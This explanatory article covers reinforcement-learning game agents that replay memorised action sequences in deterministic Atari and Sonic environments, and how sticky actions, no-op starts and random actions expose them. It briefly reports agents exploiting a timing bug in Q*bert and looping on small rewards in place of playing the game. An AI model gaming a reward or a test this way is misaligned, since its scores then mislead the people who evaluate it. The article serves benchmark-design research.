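# Learned controllers that succeed on one exact trajectory, and how random disturbance tests them

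## What it means for a controller to depend on one trajectory

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, such as a video game, receives a number after each action that measures how well it is doing, and changes itself to collect more of that number. Such programs have learned to play Atari games from raw pixels and to move simulated robots. Some of them score well by repeating one sequence of actions that works only because the environment never varies. A small disturbance, such as a button press that fails to register, can leave such a program carrying out the rest of its sequence in a situation where those actions no longer fit. Researchers therefore add random disturbances to tests, and often to training, to find out whether a controller can cope with more than the one run it has practised.

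### A maze with two goals

A small maze game in *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates the basic terms. The player starts at the left end, where it sees a green or purple signal, then walks right towards a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives +1, and reaching the other gives -1. Each time step also subtracts 0.1, so the shortest path is best. After the start, the player sees only its own location, but it can remember what it saw before.

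The *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment, which here means where the player stands and which goal is the right one. An *observation* is the part of the state that the player sees, and after the first cell it no longer includes the colour. An *action* is one move, the *reward* is the number the player receives after it, and an *episode* is one playthrough from the start to a goal. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose its next action. It is now usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from the start of an episode to its end, though OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on reinforcement learning, notes that people often use "trajectory" and "rollout" interchangeably.

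The start state, the policy's choice of action in a given state, and the environment's response to that action can each be fixed or random. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its start state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action taken and the probability that this action leads to the next state reached. If the start state, policy and environment are all fixed, one trajectory has probability 1, and the policy produces it on every run.

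In the maze, the starting state varies with the colour. The environment is deterministic, and a fully trained policy hardly varies its actions for a given colour, so it follows about two trajectories, one per colour, out of all the walks the maze permits.

An environment is *deterministic* if the same start and the same actions always give the same outcome. A deterministic game can still begin in many different states, and a policy that picks its actions at random can still play it. Random choices by the policy do little to prevent memorising, because a program can try actions at random, record the best run so far and repeat it. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the standard emulator for Atari games was deterministic and began each game in the same state. This meant that only the policy could vary.

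### Plans and feedback

*Open-loop control* follows a fixed plan without using observations made along the way. *Closed-loop control* chooses each action from the current observation, so it can correct errors. Course notes from the University of Illinois use a motor as an example. If nothing disturbs the motor, an open-loop controller brings it to the right speed. Under a constant disturbance, the speed settles off target by an amount proportional to the disturbance, and no choice of open-loop controller can change that proportion.

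The difference is larger when decisions are made in sequence. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a short route, where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, and a longer, safe route. An open-loop planner has to evaluate "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" as separate plans. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, each plan fails half the time, so the planner may well choose the safe route. A closed-loop controller can enter, look, and take whichever passage is open.

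A closed-loop controller can ignore its observations, so it can do anything a plan can do. The best closed-loop controller therefore never has a higher expected cost than the best plan. Its cost is usually significantly lower, according to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025).

That advantage comes entirely from uncertainty. In a deterministic problem, every later state follows from the start state and the time elapsed, so a rule that chooses actions from the state is equivalent to one that chooses them from the time. *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem* (2016) therefore treats closed-loop control in such problems as open-loop control described differently. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning in a deterministic environment can consist of learning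 a sequence of actions, and that many of the field's common benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so. On a deterministic benchmark, a robust player and a replay of its recorded actions get the same score.

Not all open-loop policies are fragile, though. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) describes a network for the Atari game Freeway that ignored the screen and pressed Up at every step. A disturbance that occasionally repeated the previous button press would not affect this policy, because the previous press was also Up.

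Building a controller around a single trajectory is fine if the controller also uses feedback. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a controller that takes the planned action for each moment and adds a correction proportional to the gap between the actual state and the planned one. When the noise is small, this controller's performance falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks with the fourth power of the noise's size. If the actual state gets too far from the planned one, the controller computes a new plan. A policy is brittle when it lacks this kind of correction and its task leaves little room for error.

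### Why reading the screen is not enough

A network that takes the screen as input is a closed-loop controller in form, but whether it behaves like one depends on which screens it was trained on.

If the game is deterministic, always starts in the same state, and the policy has more or less settled, every episode shows the same sequence of screens. When an episode lasts 500 steps, training shapes the network's output on those 500 screens. A vast number of functions agree on all 500 and disagree everywhere else. One might track the ball, and another might use the score counter as a clock. Both earn the same reward, so nothing in the reward favours the one that tracks the ball. After a slip, the game shows a screen outside the 500, and the network's output there depends on weights that were never trained on that screen.

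That output may be good. Nearby screens often require the same action, and the policy's path varied more early in training, so the network was also trained on other situations. It is unclear how much of that early learning the network retains.

Suau and colleagues tested this in their maze. While the player chooses its route more or less at random, it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, it can forget the signal, because it can infer the colour from its location. They call this *policy confounding*. The policy creates a correlation, here between place and colour, that holds only as long as the player keeps to its usual paths. They trained policies with PPO, which learns from the current policy's own recent runs, and then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that pushes the player from the upper path to the lower one or the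 reverse. Returns fell because the displaced players could no longer choose the correct goal, even though the ice led only through places they could have walked to in the original maze.

The timing of the decline supports this explanation. During training, the policies' returns on the icy maze at first rose along with those on the ordinary maze, then started to fall when the policies committed to particular paths. DQN, another algorithm, which learns from a stored buffer of older experience, kept performing well on the ice with a buffer of 100,000 steps but got worse when the buffer held only the latest 10,000. The damage therefore seems to come much more from narrow recent data than from the network being unable to represent the right rule. These are tiny grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic settings.

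Less direct evidence comes from larger networks. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) took networks that had learned seven deterministic Atari games and converted each network into a finite-state machine, a diagram of internal states joined by arrows. Where several arrows leave a state, the machine follows one based on the observation. They then deleted these branches one at a time, made the machine take the most frequent remaining branch instead, and kept each deletion if the score did not drop. In all seven games, they could remove all the branching without lowering the score. One machine for Space Invaders had 102 decision points and scored 1,820 both with and without them.

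Danesh and colleagues' Pong network shows that what a network attends to can be misleading. The ball starts in a slightly different position in even and odd rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. It chose a routine at a single decision point, which it reached once per round. Because that choice depended on the region around the ball and the tips of the paddles, it could be mistaken for sensible play. When Danesh and colleagues deleted all but one routine, the controller still won 21 points, the maximum.

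The experiments also included three control tasks that involve randomness. In CartPole, where the controller balances a pole from a randomly drawn starting position, pruning left two decision points. Both made sense, since they set the direction of the push according to how the pole is moving. In Lunar Lander, one machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points.

In the Atari result, the pruned machines ran in the same deterministic games, where some successful plan was bound to exist. Danesh and colleagues admit this, and reply that the networks could have used their observations in a more general way and did not. That seems fair, but it only establishes that the observations were unnecessary for the score. Finding out whether a network can cope off its usual path requires a test that forces it off that path.

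In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran one trained policy on a simulated walking body, stopped it partway through a high-scoring run, and handed the body to a different policy trained separately on the same task. On the humanoid body, PPO policies failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs, but they failed from 81.6% of the states where they took over from other PPO policies. On Ant, a four-legged body that does not easily fall over, the takeover failure rate was only 3.5%. Each humanoid policy held its upper body in its own fixed posture, so a policy that took over had to move from the other policy's posture to its own without falling.

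Lan and colleagues suggest that such policies have memorised a small set of actions for a limited number of states. This goes slightly beyond the data, because the failing policies may well have corrected small wobbles around their own gait, which would make them closed-loop within a narrow range. Policies trained to be robust to slightly disturbed observations also failed in the relay, from 77% of states on the humanoid when the preceding policy was trained by the same method. Robustness to small errors therefore seems to be different from competence in unfamiliar states, and a test with small noise mostly measures the former.

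### What small slips cost over a long episode

Even tiny disturbances matter when every step must go exactly right, because the risk of a slip accumulates over the task. If a task takes n steps and each slips independently with probability p, the chance of a flawless run is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, that chance is about 50% for 69 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500.

Suppose the policy can recover from a fraction r of its slips. Each step then ends the run in failure with probability p(1 − r), and the chance of success is (1 − p(1 − r))^n. A closed-loop policy that recovers from 95% of slips has an unrecoverable slip once in 2,000 steps on average and completes 500 steps about 78% of the time.

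| Steps (p = 1%) | No recovery | Recovers from 50% | Recovers from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 61% |

A moderate ability to recover doesn't help much in a long task. A policy will slip five times on average in 500 steps, and if it recovers from each slip only half the time, it will usually fail before the end. To finish nine times out of ten, it would have to recover from about 98% of its slips.

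The calculation assumes that slips are independent, that every unrecovered slip is fatal, and that the policy is as safe after a recovery as before it. Real tasks can be safer or riskier than this. If slips cluster in some episodes, more episodes will have no slips than the formula predicts for the same average rate. Many games also forgive errors, and the Freeway policy shows that a task may not need exact timing. But one slip can put a replayed sequence out of step with the game, so that every later action arrives at the wrong moment. The formula is therefore a guide to how quickly the danger grows with the length of the task, not a prediction of any particular score.

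### Two senses of "exploit"

People use the word *exploit* for two different things a policy may take advantage of, and noise reveals only one of them well.

A *deterministic exploit* is a sequence of actions that gains reward only because the environment repeats exactly. It doesn't require a bug in the software. For example, a program could replay memorised button presses to drive a perfect lap in a racing game. The car stays on the road, obeys every rule and wins as the designers intended, but the program doesn't observe the road, so one late turn would put the car in the barrier.

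A policy can exploit a bug without depending on repetition. Suppose a programmer forgot to make one of the barriers solid, so that cars can drive through it and skip half the track. A closed-loop policy can steer towards that barrier from any position, correct its errors on the way, and take the shortcut on every run. Random disturbances would barely lower its score.

The two can also coincide, when only exact timing triggers a bug. Machado and colleagues report that an agent can exploit bugs in the Atari game Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Some dubious high scores involve neither. They also describe agents that circle in a loop of small rewards and ignore what a human would take to be the point of the game. In such cases the software works as written, and the loop may be quite stable.

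If a policy's performance collapses under noise, that is good evidence that it relied on exact repetition, but weak evidence about whether it used a bug. A policy that still succeeds under noise may also be using one.

### Noise in the test and noise in the training

*Test-time noise* is randomness that experimenters add only when they evaluate a finished policy, with its network frozen. The score shows how well that particular policy handles disturbance. *Training-time noise* is randomness that is present while the policy is learning. If a policy does well after such training, the learning method can find a robust solution when the environment requires one. But a policy that the same method produced without noise may still be brittle.

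The maze experiments include both. Suau and colleagues first tested frozen policies on ice after training them without it, and the PPO policies got worse. They then trained PPO again while the environment replaced 20% of the player's actions with random ones, and tested the resulting policies on the ice. This time performance did not decline after the policies had settled. The noise kept pushing players off their usual paths during training, so they could no longer reliably infer the colour from their location, and remembering the signal remained useful.

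Random noise was not enough to prevent the drop in a second game, Key2Door. The player collects a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end, and nothing it can see shows whether it already has the key. Training always began in the first cell, while the test began near the door, without the key. Noise in the actions adds only situations that the player can stumble into during training, and a player that starts next to the key presumably nearly always has it by the time it reaches the door, however much it stumbles on the way.

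A poor result for a frozen policy also needs a comparison before it counts against the policy, because noise makes some tasks harder for any policy. If a path runs along the edge of a cliff, enough random steps make it better to keep farther from the edge, and even the best policy then scores lower than the best policy did without noise. One option is to test a competent controller under the same conditions. In the relay by Lan and colleagues, the policies that had produced the handover states continued from them with average failure rates below 4% on all four bodies, so the states themselves were survivable.

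## Two game agents that replay action sequences: the Brute and JERK

The Brute and JERK are designed to search for a good sequence of actions and replay it. We therefore know that they depend on repetition, which takes some effort to establish for a trained network, and can use them to check how a random disturbance affects replay. The Brute did well on some Atari games but very badly once those games became slightly unpredictable. JERK played *Sonic the Hedgehog* with a similar disturbance and still beat PPO.

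### Why Atari games repeated exactly

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, through an emulator. Machado and colleagues trace ALE's determinism to the original hardware, which had no source of randomness for games to use. The games still varied when people played them, because a person never repeats a whole game's button presses to the exact frame, but a program can do so.

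A reset may leave different values in the console's timers, registers and memory, depending on the game. The ALE's designers added code to remove these differences, so every episode began in the same configuration.

This was convenient for some research. In *Classical Planning with Simulators* (2015), Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner studied planners that try out actions in the emulator before choosing one. They list the known starting memory and the deterministic effects of actions among the games' features. For research on learning, however, the same features meant that a program could score well without learning to play.

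### How the Brute searches

The Brute deliberately exploits this. It keeps a tree of everything that has happened in its past episodes. Each node is a *history*, the full list of actions, observations and rewards since the start of an episode. The root is the empty history, and every reset returns the program to it.

In a deterministic game, the tree forks only where the Brute has tried different actions, and the Brute needs to try an action only once to learn its immediate result. In a random game, it would have to try the action many times to learn how often each result occurs.

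The Brute gives each action at each node a value. If action a from history h earns reward r and leads to history h′, then

value(h, a) = r + the highest value of any action at h′.

The Brute gives actions it has never tried a value of minus infinity. The value of a tried action at a given moment is the most points the Brute has collected from then to the end of an episode after taking it. This value is a lower bound on the points possible, because an untried branch might lead to more points.

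The program calculates these values from the end of an episode back to the start. Suppose a game lasts three steps, and in its first episode the Brute presses left, right, left and earns 0, 5 and 0 points. The last press is worth 0, the middle press is worth 5 + 0 = 5, and the first press is worth 0 + 5 = 5. In the next episode it presses left, then happens to try left again, then right, and earns 0, 0 and 20. The last two presses are each worth 20. After the opening press, right is now worth 5 and left is worth 20, so the value of the opening press rises from 5 to 20. From then on the Brute plays left, left, right, unless it deviates at random. Each update changes only the nodes of the latest episode, so it takes time proportional to that episode's length.

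The program rarely deviates at random, and does so less often at nodes it has visited more. Machado and colleagues' list of experimental settings gives the probability of a random action as 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier visits to the node. If the logarithm is natural, the program acts randomly about once in 1,400 decisions at a node with 1,000 earlier visits. Their general description of the algorithm gives a probability roughly ten times higher, 0.05/log(n + 1).

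A deviation usually leads to a history that isn't in the tree. All actions there have a value of minus infinity, and the Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly until the episode ends. The new branch replaces the old one only if this random play scores more than the best known ending. That is very unlikely near the start of a good run, where many points are still to come, and much more likely near the end. The search therefore tends to settle on an opening and then extend and improve the rest.

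Machado and colleagues justify such a narrow search by observing that in most Atari games individual actions matter much less than pursuing a longer-term goal. A program can then get further by following a few promising paths than by examining every alternative.

### Scores in the deterministic games

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods. One, DQN, trains a neural network on screen images. The other combines Sarsa, an older learning algorithm, with fixed features that describe the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Each program trained for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of continuous play, and its score was the average over its last 100 training episodes. The results below are averages over 24 trials for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN.

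| Game (deterministic) | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |

The Brute scored roughly twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, less than half as much in Seaquest, and about a quarter as much in Beam Rider. It failed almost completely in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Random button presses move the chicken back and forth and seldom get it across, so the Brute presumably had very few successes to build on.

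The Brute failed in these three games because it didn't find a good enough sequence, not because they required a player who watches the screen. A sequence at least as good as DQN's typical run existed in each game, since replaying DQN's own actions would have scored just as well. In Freeway, a workable plan can be as simple as only ever pressing Up, as the network there did.

The Brute did much better in an earlier comparison. According to Machado and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2015) reported that it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol, so the count can't be compared directly with the two wins out of five here. But even the weaker result is awkward for a benchmark, because a program that can't generalise from one screen to another beat two respected learning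 methods in Asterix and Space Invaders, and the scores alone didn't show how differently they played.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues responded by changing the ALE. Under *sticky actions*, the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the action A(t) that the game receives is

A(t) = a, with probability 1 − ς

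A(t) = A(t − 1), with probability ς

where ς is the *stickiness*. They recommend ς = 0.25. The environment makes this draw at every frame, even if the agent chooses an action only once every few frames.

They wanted a disturbance that depends only on the agent's choice and the action executed just before, that requires no changes inside the emulator, and that does not make the games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism. Sticky actions seem to come close to the last of these aims because the disturbance is so brief. If an agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the old action runs for exactly k extra frames with probability

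ς^k (1 − ς).

At a stickiness of 0.25, the new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in about 19%, two frames late in about 5%, and later than that in under 2%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds. An early version of the article by Machado and colleagues swaps ς and 1 − ς in the formula, printing it as (1 − ς)^k ς, which would make the chance of no delay (k = 0) 25% instead of 75%.

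A repeat has no effect while the agent keeps pressing the same button, so repeats can disrupt only changes of action. If a sequence contains c changes, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75^c.

| Changes of action | Chance of an exact replay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 50 | about 1 in 1.8 million |

An Atari player can easily change buttons ten times in a few seconds, so replaying a whole episode exactly is practically impossible. An inexact replay can still earn points; for example, a jump that starts a frame late often lands.

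The agents in these experiments chose an action every five frames. A change of action has no effect only if the old action repeats on all five frames, which happens about once in 1,000 changes. Sticky actions therefore mostly change the timing of the agent's actions and rarely cancel them. An agent that sees its character still moving the wrong way can also choose a different action at its next decision, with the same 75% chance of it taking effect at once.

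### What happened to the Brute

Machado and colleagues repeated the five-game experiment at a stickiness of 0.25. The table gives the new scores, with the change from the deterministic games in brackets.

| Game (sticky actions) | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 308 (−96%) | 3,411 (−18%) | 3,123 (−11%) |
| Beam Rider | 428 (−62%) | 1,851 (−12%) | 4,552 (−3%) |
| Freeway | 0.0 (−100%) | 31.8 (−1%) | 31.6 (−2%) |
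| Seaquest | 81 (−87%) | 1,204 (−10%) | 1,431 (+2%) |
| Space Invaders | 148 (−90%) | 583 (−19%) | 687 (+2%) |

The Brute went from first place to last in Asterix and Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute among the three agents. That is fair as a comparison, but Sarsa's scores also fell by 10% to 19% in four of the games. Its drop of 140 points in Space Invaders is more than seven times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Sticky actions apparently make some games a little harder for agents that respond to the screen.

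All three programs in the table trained again from scratch for 50 million frames with sticky actions switched on. The Brute's fall from 6,909 points to 308 in Asterix therefore shows that its method of learning fails in a random environment. The experiment did not measure how many points its finished Asterix sequence would have kept if noise had been added only at test time. It would probably have kept few, but a slip halfway through would at least have left the points from the first half.

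The Brute failed to learn because of how its tree branches. Machado and colleagues adapted it to randomness by having it record how often each action led to each observation and weight the outcomes by those frequencies. But an action that used to have one result may now have several, depending on how late it starts, and each visible difference creates a separate branch. The Brute can use what it has learned only if it returns to a history it has already visited.

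If episodes last 5,000 frames, the whole training run contains 10,000 of them. A path with 32 action changes will have every change happen on time about once in 10,000 attempts. If the Brute changes buttons at each decision, 32 changes take 160 frames, less than three seconds of play. Delays that make no difference on the screen don't create new branches in the tree, so the program can probably follow familiar histories for longer. But it soon reaches a history it has never seen, and from there it plays at random.

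The Brute is formally a closed-loop controller, since it looks up its observations at every step. But it cannot use them to recover from a disturbance, because it treats two histories that differ by one pixel as unrelated. Feedback is useful to DQN and Sarsa because they can apply what they learned on one screen to similar screens.

The Brute can also overvalue a plan because of a lucky run. When it has seen a history only once, it takes the reward from that run as the value of the plan. If the run went well because three actions happened to start on time, the program will prefer that plan until enough worse results lower the average, and it rarely returns to the same place to collect them.

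### What DQN's steady scores mean

DQN was also retrained under noise, so its nearly unchanged scores show only that it can learn policies that tolerate sticky actions. The experiment did not test the policies learned in the deterministic games under noise.

Some indirect evidence suggests that those policies could recover from small errors. DQN and Sarsa both took a random action about 1% of the time, and these actions counted towards their scores. At that rate, nearly every episode of 500 decisions (about 42 seconds) contains at least one random action, so DQN must have earned most of its points in deterministic games despite them. The Brute deviated from its stored action sequence far less often, and when it did, it usually could not return to it for the rest of the episode.

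A benchmark with sticky actions is useful even without tests on frozen policies, because a method like the Brute can no longer rank first. Machado and colleagues compared their new scores with published ones across 60 games, and DQN and Sarsa had got worse in only three: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Researchers could therefore adopt sticky actions without casting doubt on most earlier results.

Many did adopt it. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning experiments, turned sticky actions on by default. Its comparison found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, but Rainbow stayed ahead. In Space Invaders, Rainbow seemed to do better with them. The ALE itself has repeated the previous action with a default probability of 25% since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*,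 part of the ALE's current documentation.

The older behaviour is still available, though. For Pong, the Farama Foundation lists a repeat probability of 25% for the v0 and v5 variants and zero for the v4 variants. Some v4 variants instead vary how many frames an action lasts, but PongDeterministic-v4 and PongNoFrameskip-v4 have neither source of variation. A Pong score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variant produced it.

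### JERK and the Sonic benchmark

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) introduced a benchmark built from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs and jumps through a long level towards its right-hand end. They set aside 11 of the 58 levels for testing. To see whether experience on the other 47 helps a program learn a new level quickly, they allow it only 1 million timesteps of practice on each test level. A timestep is four frames, or a fifteenth of a second.

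The player earns points in proportion to the distance covered to the right, up to 9,000 for reaching the end of the level, and loses points by moving left. Finishing quickly adds up to 1,000 more. An episode ends when the player finishes, loses a life or has played for about five minutes, and the next one starts from the same saved position. A program's score on a level is its average over all its episodes there, including early ones in which it is still exploring.

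Deterministic games reward scripted solutions, so Nichol and colleagues require a form of noise called *sticky frame skip*. Each action lasts four frames, but with probability 0.25 it starts one frame late and the previous action continues for that frame. The delay never exceeds one frame, whereas it can last several under the ALE's sticky actions.

JERK, short for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", never looks at the screen. It uses only the rewards, and it has two kinds of episode.

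In an exploring episode, JERK runs right for 100 timesteps, occasionally holding the jump button for four timesteps at a time. If this doesn't increase its total reward, it runs left for 70 timesteps, jumping periodically, then tries going right again. When the episode ends, it finds the moment when its total reward was highest and stores the actions up to that point with their score.

In a replaying episode, JERK takes the stored sequence with the best average score and plays it from the start. If the sequence runs out before the episode does, JERK presses no buttons, which keeps Sonic roughly where he is. After the episode, it adds the new result to that sequence's average. Nichol and colleagues included this step because in a random environment one good result might be luck. If a sequence does worse on later replays, its average falls, and JERK switches to another sequence once that one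 has a higher average.

The probability that JERK replays is 0.25 plus the fraction of the practice time already used. It reaches 1 after three quarters of the time, and from then on JERK only replays.

| Agent | Average score on the test levels |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, pretrained on the other levels | 2,969 |
| PPO, pretrained on the other levels | 3,128 |
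| Humans | 7,438 |

JERK's average score was 28% higher than PPO's, and it outscored PPO on seven of the 11 levels. Rainbow's average was well above JERK's, but JERK outscored it on four levels. At the end of practice, when JERK was only replaying action sequences, it averaged 2,307 points, compared with 1,755 for PPO and 3,706 for Rainbow.

### Why replay was tolerable in Sonic

Nichol and colleagues suggest that JERK beat PPO because it has a perfect memory and explores in a way tailored to the game. This explains how JERK found good sequences, but not why they still worked when noise changed their timing. They did not report JERK's score without noise, so the reasons have to be inferred from the design of the program and the benchmark.

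Sonic's milder noise probably explains a small part of the difference at most. The average delay after a change of action is a quarter of a frame in Sonic and a third in the ALE. In both, a change has a 75% chance of taking effect without delay, so sequences with the same number of changes have the same chance of an exact replay.

JERK's sequences do contain fewer changes. If it has a 10% chance of jumping at every timestep, it jumps seven or eight times in 100 timesteps, making about 15 changes in just under seven seconds. In the same time, a program choosing at random among the ALE's 18 actions every five frames makes about 75. Even so, all 15 changes happen on time in only one replay out of 75, so JERK's replays were nearly always inexact, but they still earned points.

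The most important reason is probably that its sequences consist mainly of running right. This earns points almost anywhere in a level, so the actions after a slip usually still make sense. In Space Invaders, the right moves and shots depend on where the aliens are, so actions meant for one arrangement may be useless in another. JERK in Sonic resembles the network that always pressed Up in Freeway, except that it also jumps.

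JERK's way of recording results also suits noise better than the Brute's. It ignores the screen and averages the results of each whole sequence, so every replay improves its estimate of that sequence. The Brute starts a new branch whenever the screen looks different and has to learn about each branch separately. JERK's averages also favour sequences that survive small delays over those that worked once by luck, so noise during practice helps it choose plans that tolerate noise.

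JERK also faced weak competition. The other agents trained for one million timesteps, or 4 million frames, less than a tenth of what the Atari agents had in the experiment with the Brute. In Space Invaders with sticky actions, DQN scored only 212 after 10 million frames, compared with 687 after 50 million. PPO in particular may not have had enough practice on the Sonic levels. Given hundreds of millions of timesteps on the training levels, a single PPO policy averaged over 9,800 points on six of them, close to the maximum. The benchmark as designed can therefore be played very well, and JERK's final average of 2,307 points is tolerable only by comparison with agents that had just begun to learn.

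JERK's results also vary a lot between levels. It averaged 3,702 points in Green Hill Zone but only 267 in Lava Reef Zone. Some Sonic levels have obstacles that a blind plan is unlikely to get past reliably, such as a swing that the player must jump from at exactly the right time. It is unclear whether the noise or poor exploration held JERK back in Lava Reef Zone. Replaying its stored sequences with the noise switched off would help tell the two apart, because a sequence that the noise had spoiled would then recover its original score.

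An agent can score well on a noisy benchmark without looking at the screen. In Hydrocity Zone, JERK averaged 2,613 points without using any pixels, compared with 1,250 for the pretrained PPO, the best of the four learning agents.

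## Ways of adding randomness to a test, compared

Sticky actions are one of several ways to make a deterministic game vary. Researchers have also delayed the player's first action, started the player partway through a game, replaced some of its actions with random ones and varied how long each action lasts. A good scheme makes memorised sequences fail but does as little harm as possible to the performance of a player that responds to the screen. The schemes differ a lot in how well they do each of these.

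### One agent evolved with noise and one without

In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (2015), Hausknecht and Stone tested three ways of adding randomness on two agents. Both agents came from an earlier project, which Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues described in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (2014). In neuroevolution, a program scores a population of neural networks by how well they play, then breeds altered copies of the best ones. The first agent, memorizing-NEAT, evolved in fully deterministic games. The second, randomized-NEAT, evolved in the same games with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each frame, or about one every three seconds.

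Hausknecht and Stone wanted a scheme that lowers memorizing-NEAT's scores without lowering randomized-NEAT's. They tested both agents on all 61 games that the ALE supported at the time.

Hausknecht and Stone first tried a *no-op start*, in which the game begins with a random number of "do nothing" actions, from 0 to 499. This changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But it also greatly reduced randomized-NEAT's scores, and they concluded that it may be too harsh. Random actions during play drastically reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores even at a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the previous action, the scheme that later became sticky actions, reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores just as much and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT's, so they judged it the best of the three.

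Randomized-NEAT evolved with random actions, so its tolerance of them is unsurprising. Its tolerance of repeated actions is more informative because its training didn't include them. Its trouble with no-op starts is consistent with what happened when simulated walkers took over from one another, where practice with small errors didn't necessarily prepare a policy for an unfamiliar situation. The long wait may also be a simpler reason for the trouble. It can last 499 frames, or more than eight seconds, and in some games a player that stands still that long will probably lose a life before any policy has control.

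Randomized-NEAT tolerated noise better than memorizing-NEAT but scored lower in the deterministic games. One possible reason is that some of memorizing-NEAT's points came from exact timing, which doesn't earn points in a noisy game. Another is that noise slows evolution down, because luck sometimes lets a weak network outscore a strong one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

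Hausknecht and Stone converted the results to z-scores, which measure how far a score lies from the average of the results they were comparing for that game. This lets them combine 61 games with very different scoring systems, but z-scores don't show how many points either agent lost, so a drop could mean losing a tenth of the points or nearly all of them. Each result also comes from a single evaluation of the 61 games, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one game's score.

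### Changing only the start

No-op starts restore a source of variation that human players introduced by starting at different moments. Some Atari games drew pseudo-random numbers from a sequence with a fixed starting value. Hausknecht and Stone explain that programmers advanced this sequence at every frame, even on the title screen, so the numbers a game used depended on when the person began playing. A program that always starts at the same frame gets the same numbers every time. Making it wait a random number of frames changes the numbers and also lets enemies and other moving objects reach different positions.

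Once play begins, however, the game is as deterministic as before, so a policy can still pass by memorising a separate sequence of actions for each start. Waits of 0 to 30 frames give only 31 starts. A training run of 10,000 episodes gives the program about 320 attempts from each, and even with waits of up to 499 frames, it gets about 20 attempts per start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under no-op starts, which prevent only the simplest kind of open-loop control.

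The test is much harder for a frozen policy that always trained from the same starting point. With waits of 0 to 499 frames, it begins from that point in one episode out of 500.

The effect of a wait also depends on the game. Machado and colleagues say that no-op starts have no effect in Freeway, which seems to conflict with Hausknecht and Stone's finding that scores changed in every game except Pitfall. The length of the wait might explain the difference, since standing still for eight seconds uses up more playing time than a short wait.

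*Human starts* produce more variety. The tester saves a set of states from a person's play and begins each episode from one of them at random. An episode may begin late in a game, in a position that the agent's own play would never have reached. As with no-op starts, everything after the first state is deterministic, and Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still do well. That must depend on the agent having practised from the same states. If the tester keeps the states out of training, the agent can't have memorised a sequence of actions for them, and the test measures competence in unfamiliar situations.

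Choosing the states for human starts is difficult. The researcher's choice can favour one kind of player, and scores from different states aren't comparable. For example, an agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but if it takes over near the end, there may be only a few left.

Both schemes leave the agent in full control of its actions, so once it learns how to begin from each starting point, it can still carry out a perfectly timed exploit, such as the one in Q\*bert.

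### Random actions and the ledge in Q\*bert

Noise during play prevents this kind of preparation, because the next disturbance can come at any moment. The simplest version has a small chance of replacing each of the agent's actions with a random legal one. Many learning programs explore in a similar way, so the method was already familiar when Hausknecht and Stone ran their comparison. Earlier Atari experiments had used a rate of 5%. Since 0.5% was enough to disrupt memorizing-NEAT, they suggested that researchers could use less noise and let their agents score higher.

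Random actions don't change the game's rules, and a memorised sequence runs exactly as practised between disturbances. At a rate of 0.5% per frame, the chance of n frames passing undisturbed is 0.995^n. This is 61% for 100 frames, or just under two seconds, and falls to 5% for ten seconds and about one in 70 million for a minute. Random actions will therefore disrupt a policy that replays a whole game, but usually not one that recognises a familiar position and then plays a memorised two-second routine.

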